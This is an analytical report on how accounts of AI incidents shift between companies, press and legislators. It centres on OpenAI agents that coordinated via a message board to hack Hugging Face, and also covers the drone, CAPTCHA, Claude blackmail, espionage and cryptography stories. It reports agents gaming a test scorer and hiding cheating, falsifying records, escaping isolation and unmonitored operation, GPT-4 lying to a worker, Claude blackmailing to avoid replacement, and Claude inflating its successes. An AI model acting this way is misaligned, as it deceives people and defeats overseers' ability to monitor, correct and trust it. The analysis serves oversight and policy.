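The longest set of questions came on 10 August in a letter from 29 House Democrats, including Greg Casar and Ramirez (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked 23 numbered questions and wanted OpenAI to release the logs. Ten days earlier, Ramirez had signed a letter about "OpenAI models". The later letter says that "an AI agent" did the hacking and "used" two models, which is less accurate than the earlier description.

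Its five footnotes show where the members got their facts:

| Source | Type | What the members used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Company post | The break-in and the suspicion that an AI agent was behind it |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Company post | Responsibility for the hack and the lowered safeguards |
| Politico, 28 July | News story | "More than four days loose on the internet" and a second target |
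| OpenAI, 4 August | Company post | Other incidents during outside testing |
| Axios, 26 July | News story | A planned preview of OpenAI's most powerful model for the White House |

Two of the three company posts are OpenAI's, so the members had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account when questioning the company. Hugging Face's notice was the main independent source because Hugging Face had its own logs.

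Two further questions are based on Reuters reports that the letter mentions but doesn't footnote. Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and the members asked OpenAI to "describe each such case", which takes for granted that the cases existed. Reuters also reported that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. The members asked for every instance of this "OpenAI is aware of", so the company could answer that there were none.

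They handled a third secondhand claim better. They wrote that models under evaluation reportedly ran on a system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and asked, "Is that accurate?" They named no source, but the claim matches what an anonymous employee told Booth for TIME. OpenAI's final account largely supports it. Automated monitors that read agents' reasoning covered most of the company's internal coding agents but did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

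The members also exaggerated in places. They wrote of a model hacking other firms "in defiance of human commands", but OpenAI had described technical barriers and a test in which the models were told to hack. The phrase follows an "if", though a reader could miss that.

The last question, about what OpenAI "still" does not know about the incident, is the most unusual. Another is whether the company believes it has found every unauthorised action and, if not, what prevents a full count. A good answer would have given Congress a dated list of unknowns to compare with later changes to the account.

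By then, OpenAI had already described earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own infrastructure, in a public talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. The House letter mentions neither. Collecting 29 signatures takes time, so the text may have been finished before the talk.

### What the August reports changed

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The two reports are 37 and 91 pages long (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so most policymakers probably learned of them from someone else's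 summary.

The biggest change in the retelling was in scale. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to share a message board. Roughly 1,200 used it, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the 1,200 as "thousands of AI agents", perhaps through confusion with the much larger number that OpenAI had launched. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* more accurately described "hundreds" of attackers.

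The table follows five claims from the first version to the latest. "House letter" means the letter of 10 August.

| Claim | First version | Press version | Lawmakers' version | Latest finding | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents | OpenAI: "an AI agent" | Axios: "thousands" | House letter: "an AI agent" | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | Revision, with exaggeration by Axios |
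| What they were after | OpenAI: the test's solutions | Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*: the answers | House letter: the answers | Wijk and colleagues: mainly clues to how the test was scored | Revision, but the first version was too certain |
| How long it lasted | Hugging Face: a weekend | Politico: four days | House letter: more than four days | Intrusion from 11 to 13 July; unauthorised internet access from May | Revision of the dates; OpenAI first omitted May and June |
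| How isolated the test was | OpenAI: "highly isolated" | CNBC: a "training environment" | Ogles and Ramirez: "otherwise isolated" | Agents could exchange messages through a shared service | Distortion by omission |
| Which models took part | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model | Axios headline: "one of its models" | Cantwell: one model; House letter: two | Mainly the internal prototype, with Sol in a smaller role | Distortion in the headline and by Cantwell; revision of who did most |

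The House members did not distort the number of agents, since OpenAI had used the singular and none of the sources in their footnotes seems to have given a count. OpenAI's omissions are harder to excuse, because its 21 July statement left out earlier events that its technical report describes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

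OpenAI staff had known for weeks some of what the August reports added, so the reports were less of a revision than they appear. In its defence, OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the early July security response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The people who drafted the statement may have known even less. If so, nobody set out to mislead, but the statement still left out evidence the company had.

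OpenAI's summary also differs from its technical report. The summary's 16-event timeline omits the 27 June alert, arguably the most embarrassing event in the technical report. Yet OpenAI judges itself more harshly in the summary, writing that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical report has "could have". An aide would need to read both documents to get the full facts and the frankest judgement.

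#### What the agents wanted

The two August accounts don't quite agree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI said that looking up solutions online was "a primary driver" of the incident, though it also described agents that, because of what they believed about the scorer, kept attacking for days after finding the correct answer.

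With 700 agents involved, both motives were probably present, but the emphasis still matters for policy. A developer can lock the answers away if agents are only trying to get them. Agents trying to fool the scorer are a bigger problem for a regulator who relies on test results, because those results may be wrong.

#### The caveat that fell away

Both accounts include caveats that retellings usually left out. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given, by accident, a task that was impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software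 that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

That last figure comes from a test OpenAI ran after the event, and the company has an interest in the result. The caveat doesn't make the break-in harmless, since customers also set impossible tasks without knowing it. But the caveat does matter for estimating how often such behaviour will occur outside a laboratory. Casar and Senator Richard Blumenthal left the impossible tasks out of two letters they sent in September, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left them out of his opening statement at the Senate hearing. All three had seen or cited the outside investigation.

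### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

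METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Few intermediaries describe their own incentives so openly, and a legislator should probably trust the report more because of it, while remembering that the tone may be milder than the findings.

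Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated, so some distortion was already in the logs before anyone read them. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used AI to read much of it. According to Semafor, these AI analysts sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and described the agents' conduct too charitably. This probably has little effect on the main counts, but it may affect judgements about what the agents intended.

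#### The argument with Congress

OpenAI answered the House members on 31 August, a week after their deadline. It pointed them to its conference talk, its post, the outside investigation and technical reports from other companies. Two days later, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient". He wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not a public release of the logs, and objected that the dates covered left out the May message board and the later attack on OpenAI.

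He listed nine questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had got online without permission, whether it had told any government agency about the incident, and whether it had found every unauthorised action. He also wrote that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" what Reuters had reported about disconnected monitoring.

Casar's second letter is much more accurate than the one he led in August. It gives the figures of 1,200 and 700 and the correct dates of the inquiry, and it mentions the June alert that OpenAI's summary had left out. Its one noticeable mistake is saying that OpenAI let the evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. In July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs before restarting the tests two days later.

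A week later, Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to Altman that OpenAI had allowed the investigators data on only "a single week". The agreed period was 18 days. The error may have begun with the investigators. In a short post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) described 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, but a footnote in the full report gives the longer dates. The investigators read almost nothing from before 7 July, so "a single week" fairly describes what they examined, but it overstates how narrowly OpenAI had set the limits. Blumenthal's letter also cites the full report, so his staff could have caught the difference.

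In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compared the arrangement to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Wijk and colleagues at METR were far more positive, praising OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted records and calling the exercise "an excellent precedent". Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish this much. A company that receives only criticism for such openness may not repeat it.

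Both sides have a point, and the limits weakened some conclusions more than others. The number of agents on the board that week is probably about right, but METR listed whether the week was typical as an open question. A legislator deciding whether to regulate needs to know that more than the exact number of agents.

OpenAI's report and METR's are separate analyses of records that came from OpenAI, so they are not independent investigations. When Casar, the press and witnesses at a hearing all cite the figure of 1,200, they are relying on the same count.

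### The senators' letters in September

Blumenthal's letter of 9 September relied on a different kind of source than the House letter did. Its six footnotes cite the METR report, the Times, a website by independent researchers, a discussion forum and two posts on X. The researchers said they had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

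In the body of the letter, Blumenthal kept some of the uncertainty, writing that the agents were "identifying themselves as OpenAI" and "may have" impersonated the site's administrators. He dropped the first qualification in his questions, where he asked how OpenAI had failed to notice that "its agents" had posted the messages over several weeks. Four questions later, he cited the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had found out by June and cut off access. An aide who copied only the earlier question into a memo would present an unverified attribution as fact and leave out the evidence that OpenAI may have noticed.

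Blumenthal also argued that the incident showed the need for his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. That gave him a reason to prefer the account in which OpenAI noticed nothing, though it doesn't make the letter wrong.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the same week and sent Altman 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. The investigators' statement about redactions covered only their own report and only what mattered to their conclusions, so it doesn't contradict his complaint.

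Axios reports that Hawley acted in response to OpenAI's findings. The Washington Examiner instead links the investigation to alarm over a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hawley's letter partly supports both accounts, since it also cites three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. A summary that mentioned only one reason would give a rather different idea of what Hawley wanted to find out.

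The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* presents Hawley's party as the important fact, because most of the pressure in Congress had come from Democrats. It also reports that OpenAI had just asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice when a model bypasses security controls. The notice requirement would presumably have applied to the May and June incidents.

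### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on the subject one day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page gives the hearing's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which suggests that the organisers saw the matter as a security threat.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. The witnesses could describe the incident without him, but only OpenAI could have explained why staff let the test continue after 27 June. His absence also left nobody to challenge the witnesses' accounts on the company's behalf. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to stay away, since an advocacy group had sued it over the incident the day before the hearing.

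#### Three witnesses and one event

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". Painter, METR's president, was not one of the three people who worked at OpenAI, so he was passing on his colleagues' findings. He gave the figures 1,200 and 700, and described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat the test and hide the cheating.

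According to Liu, Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, but METR's report puts the number in the tens of thousands. Painter may have used a narrower count, or Liu may have misheard him. The difference affects the share of agents that joined the message board, which would be 12% if there were 10,000 agents but only 4% if there were 30,000.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said of the incident, "These are our warning shots," and added that next time "we may not be so lucky". He told senators that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people, and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Apollo does such evaluations, so it would benefit if the advice were followed, but it also has better grounds than most for giving it.

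When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the previous year had found reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. People are likely to repeat the short answer more often than the explanation. An aide who summarized the exchange as "AIs already talk in a secret code" would omit that the finding concerned one model and that its reasoning was partly understandable, and would confuse a model's reasoning with messages between models.

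Kokotajlo, who once worked on forecasts at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, spent more of his opening statement on what might come next than on the events of July. He gave about a 50% chance, which he said was a personal guess, that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He said swarms of agents would then be hundreds of times larger, and people might not notice misbehaviour until it was too late.

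Kokotajlo described the swarm that attacked Hugging Face as "about a thousand strong", which is between the 700 attackers and the 1,200 on the message board. The rounding is harmless in a five-minute talk. It is more important to separate the break-in from his forecast about automated research. The break-in is good evidence that agents can knowingly go beyond their task and cooperate in doing so, but it provides very little evidence about whether research will be automated by 2028. Kokotajlo has other arguments for that. A senator could accept everything METR found and still put the chance of automation by 2028 at 10%.

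One of the investigators had also drawn a dramatic conclusion. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in its subtitle. The investigator stated that the opinions were personal and did not represent the employer or the other investigators, but a hurried reader could easily attribute them to METR anyway.

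The two remaining witnesses broadened the discussion. Paul Ohm, a law professor, discussed who should pay when an agent causes damage. Kurt Gaudette, of the security firm Dragos, described a failed attack on a Mexican water utility in which an AI system had guided a human attacker. Agents acting without anyone's instruction are a different danger, but a summary headed "AI agent attacks" could easily merge the two.

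#### What senators made of it

The senators Liu quotes disagreed about what to do, though not along party lines, and none disputed the facts of the incident. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage: "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley favoured the standards that apply to other products. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that nobody knows how many such incidents companies have not disclosed.

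Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that slowing down would help China. Ernst said that if America pauses, "we're not going to see China pause". Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which heavily restricts the internet, would let agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

None of METR's findings could settle that argument, because it depends on what the Chinese government would do. The senators seem to have accepted the same facts and disagreed because of their different beliefs about China, unlike the councillors in the Danish experiments, who misread figures that conflicted with their politics. Better reporting of the incident would not have reduced the senators' disagreement much. It could do more to address Kim's concern, since the number of undisclosed incidents is a factual question that investigators could partly answer from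 logs.

Courts and state attorneys general may get further than Casar and his colleagues, whose letters could only ask for the logs, because they can usually compel a company to hand over documents. The lawsuit, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asks a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to The Next Web, 15 states have told the company to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general have opened a broader investigation. In Europe, the AI Office has sent OpenAI requests for information.

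## Other AI incidents and how their retellings compare with the originals

The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, but one case can't show whether retellings distort other incidents in the same ways. Five other AI stories from 2023 to 2026 have enough documentation to compare the first account with the widely read version, look for a policymaker's version, and check whether a correction followed.

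Policymakers' own words are available only for the most recent story, about cryptography. A search for speeches, letters or transcripts in which a policymaker repeated the 2023 drone story found none, and the search did not cover the other three stories. We therefore can't tell what policymakers believed about the older cases, only what they could have read.

### The Air Force drone (2023)

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He told a story about an AI-controlled drone that had orders to destroy missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. When the operator refused, the drone attacked the operator. The society published the story in its conference report, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

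The Guardian (2023) reported Hamilton's story on 1 June as "a virtual test staged by the US military". Air Force Times (2023) was more careful, attributing the story to the society's post and writing that Hamilton "reportedly" said it. Its sister publication, Defense News, had tried to check with Hamilton's test wing, which replied that he was unavailable.

The Air Force then denied that any such simulation had taken place. According to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*, the Air Force said people had taken the remarks "out of context", while Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton's explanation is more convincing, because he had described a test, and more context would not turn that into a thought experiment. The Air Force blamed people who seem to have repeated his remarks fairly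 accurately.

The main error was therefore in the first account. Most of the news stories would count as accurate by Sumner and colleagues' method, because they matched the conference report. An aide could have caught the error only by asking whether any written record of the test existed.

The correction came quickly, but some accounts kept repeating the story. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) found an Instagram video from 2 June that presented the simulation as real. The same day, ACLJ (2023), a conservative legal advocacy group, reported the denial but still called the event "just a simulation" and wrote that the Air Force was trying to "play cleanup".

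ACLJ had some reason for suspicion, since the Air Force might also have denied such an embarrassing test if it had run one. The denial alone is weak evidence. Hamilton's admission that he misdescribed his own work is stronger, because officers don't usually gain from such admissions. Tuquero reports that Hamilton also maintained that the scenario was possible. A legislator who learned only that the story was false might wrongly conclude that the Air Force had tested for this danger and not found it.

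### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA (2023)

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test in which the model sought help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. In the exchange Vice quoted in its widely read story, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

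The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test and published a record of it. In the opening prompt, ARC told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was "to hire a human" to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also included the email address and password for an existing TaskRabbit account. The goal and the idea of hiring someone therefore came from the researchers.

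GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself, since nothing in those instructions told it to deceive anyone. The lie is evidence that the model would mislead a person to finish a task, but not that it would think of recruiting people or choose such a task on its own.

OpenAI's description started with the message to the worker and left out the prompt. Vice worked from that description, so it would have had to ask ARC to learn what the researchers had contributed. Vice did tell readers that ARC had conducted a test. As in the studies of press releases, the publishing institution had dropped the caveat before a reporter saw the finding.

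The omission later affected how people classified the event. The AI Incident Database files it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although researchers had set the goal. An official counting entries in that category would include a model that was following its instructions, though dishonestly. The entry also lists OpenAI among those harmed, without explaining how.

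Critics did check the original record. The Substack essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* describes the six-page document and argues that most people know only sensational versions of the story. The title is unfair to ARC, since the evidence against those versions comes from a document ARC released. But the essay is probably right that few people read the document. A correction that requires readers to find a separate file is unlikely to reach many legislators.

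### Claude's blackmail test (2025)

Anthropic published the results of another deception test in May 2025, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. A system card describes a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the relevant passage at length on his blog.

Anthropic's testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

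The best-known figure is that Claude did this in 84% of runs. In those runs, the emails said the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. The passage does not give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell how precise the 84% is.

Several journalists kept the main caveat. Fortune (2025) called the test fictional and mentioned the instruction about long-term consequences. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said the emails were fictional. PC Gamer's headline gave the 84% figure without the conditions, as if it described Claude's ordinary behaviour, but the article later said that the figure "requires context".

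IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* made a subtler mistake in a caveat it kept, writing that Claude had "no ethical alternatives available". Anthropic had designed the test so that Claude could either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Accepting was ethical, so Claude lacked only an ethical way to stay in service. The article also called it "clear" that more capable models are more likely to act for their own survival, which is too general a conclusion to draw from this test.

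Overall, the press reported this test better than the CAPTCHA test. One likely reason is that Anthropic described the set-up in the same passage as the result, so reporters who quoted the result would almost certainly have seen the set-up too. Reporters may also have become more familiar with such tests in the two years between the tests.

An accurate account of the test is still useful to a legislator. Testers looked for conditions under which Claude would resort to blackmail, and they found some. The result doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter blackmail, because few of them will recreate those conditions.

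### The AI-run espionage campaign (2025)

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack, unlike the drone, CAPTCHA and blackmail stories. Hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its successes to the hackers and sometimes made them up.

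Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, wrote that AI had performed "up to 90%" of the intrusion activity, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate but omits its lower end. The headline also dropped the word "reported" from Anthropic's title, where it had allowed for earlier undisclosed campaigns. Underhill was more careful in the article's first sentence, calling the campaign "what appears to be the first documented case".

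Even an exact quotation of the percentage could mislead, because it measures the AI's share of the tactical work, not its share of the responsibility. Humans did the remaining 10% to 20%, which included decisions without which the attack would not have happened. A legislator who hears "90% autonomous" may wrongly think the AI chose its own victims.

Anthropic's announcement first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The company soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original wording could easily have overstated the speed a hundredfold or more, and anyone who had already copied it into a memo would have had to revisit the page to notice the correction.

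Some security researchers asked for more evidence, objecting that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would help other companies look for the same attackers. Without these, outsiders had to take much of the account on trust. Like OpenAI in July 2026, Anthropic had reasons both to play up the incident and to play it down. A dramatic campaign made Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look skilled, but it also meant that hackers had got past the company's safeguards. The executive summary calls those safeguards sophisticated and "generally effective" before it describes the campaign.

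The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Members can press a company for details at a hearing, but the company's testimony does not give them a second source. They could learn more by asking which victims or government agencies had confirmed the attack from their own records.

### The undisclosed cryptography findings (2026)

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and did not publish their methods, so in December 2026 the public could not see any of the evidence and had to rely on official confirmation.

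Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. According to the summary, neither attack affected any system in actual use, so publishing the details was relatively safe. Publishing a working attack on cryptography that people rely on would be far more dangerous, so the secrecy in December was well justified.

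#### Two official statements on one day

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US systems and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the agency wrote that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat".

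The same day, the NSA and two other bodies issued a calmer joint statement, saying their "current assessment" was that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Both statements can be true. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters for data that must stay secret for decades. But a legislator whose aide quoted only one statement would get a very different impression depending on which one it was. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a story for the cybersecurity news site The Record, avoided this by reporting both.

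News stories tended to drop the words "our current assessment" from the reassurance. The words are missing from Matishak and Martin's quotation of it, and from the versions in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026) and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026). Without them, a provisional judgement sounds settled, and a later change could look like a broken promise.

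*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) errs in the other direction. The article opens by saying the government warned that advanced AI is getting closer to breaking the encryption that all of modern life depends on. The agencies had referred only to "some cryptography currently in use". Geller quotes that phrase in the next sentence, and a line under the headline says there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, so only a reader who stopped very early would be badly misled.

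#### How British and American officials put it

British officials reworded the American reassurance too. The American statement denied that the threat was "immediate and widespread", which leaves open an immediate threat to a few valuable targets, for example. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said it agreed with the NSA that the danger could be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive. That wording rules out an immediate threat of any size. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "there is no immediate threat".

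This may be a case of minimising, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure. Whitehouse had classified information and may have known that the stronger reassurance was correct. The American agencies may have meant the same thing and worded it loosely. The newspaper paraphrased the statement from Burnham's office and may have left out part of it.

Whitehouse said the discovery was new, valid and separate from research on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. He said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

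His account of where the information came from affects how much weight the British confirmation deserves. If British experts checked the mathematics themselves, their confirmation is close to a second piece of evidence. If they relied on the American assessment, Britain's statement and the NSA's are shared-source reports. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid," which suggests some checking, but the public doesn't know who did it. Eight technology companies also supported the American call for faster upgrades, but their support does not amount to eight confirmations of the discovery.

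Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, issued a written statement on 5 December. The passages Caputo and colleagues quote praise cooperation between the companies and the government but do not describe the weaknesses or their severity. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." This may have calmed the public, but it does not rule out a serious threat.

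#### Guesses in place of details

Experts commented publicly on what the agencies had left unsaid, though they had very different grounds for their views. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several of their accounts:

| Person | What they said | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare | Assume the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two common methods | A briefing he could not fully describe |
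| Filippo Valsorda, cryptography engineer | It may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer | The methods that the NSA's guidance singled out |
| Bruce Schneier, security writer | P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken" in the sense cryptographers use | A source he considered reliable |
| Rob Joyce, former NSA official | People were reading too much into the advisories | His own reading of them |

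Prince was advising a precaution, Valsorda was drawing an inference and Schneier was reporting secondhand. A memo that merged their accounts into "experts say AI has broken elliptic-curve encryption" would lose these distinctions. The word "broken" is especially risky because cryptographers use it for any attack that beats the intended level of security, even one too slow to carry out.

On 3 December, according to Soghoian, the US standards agency NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. This appears to mean the work published on 30 November, but a hurried reader could mistake the statement for a verdict on the secret findings.

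The companies cleared up part of the confusion two days later in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that their discoveries were separate, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers, but they did not name any algorithms. The White House shared the statement on X, so it reached policymakers. The companies also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so policymakers had helped to shape the statement.

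The companies' description of their own plans may be the most useful evidence in the statement. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company wouldn't lightly take on that much extra work, so for a legislator, the new schedule is better evidence of how seriously the labs take the problem than the reassurance is.

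Even fewer people may relay future accounts. Soghoian, who thinks NIST should speak for the government on cryptography instead of the NSA, cites a Reuters report of 6 December. According to the report, the NSA had shut down the labs' cryptography research and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, the NSA would decide much of what legislators and allied governments learn about the findings.

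### Which caveats disappear

The table compares some of the caveats in these stories. A source can appear as having kept one caveat and lost another.

| Story | Caveat | Kept by | Lost or changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Nobody had run the test | Tuquero | The Guardian, before the denial; ACLJ, after it |
| CAPTCHA | Researchers set the task and supplied the account | Alignment Research Center | OpenAI; AI Incident Database |
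| Blackmail | The scenario was fictional | Fortune, Axios, IBTimes UK | PC Gamer, in its headline |
| Espionage | AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Anthropic | Underhill, as "up to 90%" |
| Cryptography | The reassurance was a "current assessment" | NSA | Matishak and Martin, Paoletto, Caputo and colleagues |
| Cryptography | The findings affected "some" cryptography | Martin | Geller, in the opening line |

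Retellings fairly reliably included the fact that an incident happened in a test, at least in the body of an article. They were more likely to omit what the testers had done to produce the behaviour. "In a test, GPT-4 hired a worker" mentions the test but leaves out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire one. Retellings of the Hugging Face breach had the same problem when they mentioned a test but not its impossible tasks. If an aide has room for only one caveat, the instructions the model received are probably more informative than the word "test".

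The number of trials is the hardest caveat to trace because the original accounts often didn't include it, so journalists can't be blamed for leaving it out. The CAPTCHA story is based on a single conversation, the system card's passage on blackmail gives a percentage without the number of runs, and the drone story involved no trials.

Minimising was harder to find than exaggeration. The Air Force's "out of context" statement, the opening of Anthropic's espionage report and the British rewording are mild or disputable examples. OpenAI's omission of its May and June warning signs is a clearer one. Minimising may not be rare, though, because people remember these stories for their drama, and an incident that a company successfully made sound dull would not have become famous enough to include.

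For the same reason, five hand-picked cases cannot show how often any kind of distortion occurs. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with a complete set of first accounts, including those that nobody repeated, and look for retellings of each in the press and the congressional record. One such set would be every worrying test result in a year's system cards.

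## Historical cases of technical advice to governments in emergencies

With most AI incidents, outsiders cannot compare what an official was told with what technical staff knew at the time. They can do so for some older emergencies because inquiries later obtained the internal documents and questioned the people involved. These cases are a biased sample, since governments seldom hold inquiries into advice that was relayed accurately and worked. Inquiry members also know how events turned out, which can make an ignored warning look clearer than it was.

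### Three Mile Island (1979)

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had the instruments, so state officials initially relied on its account. That afternoon, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

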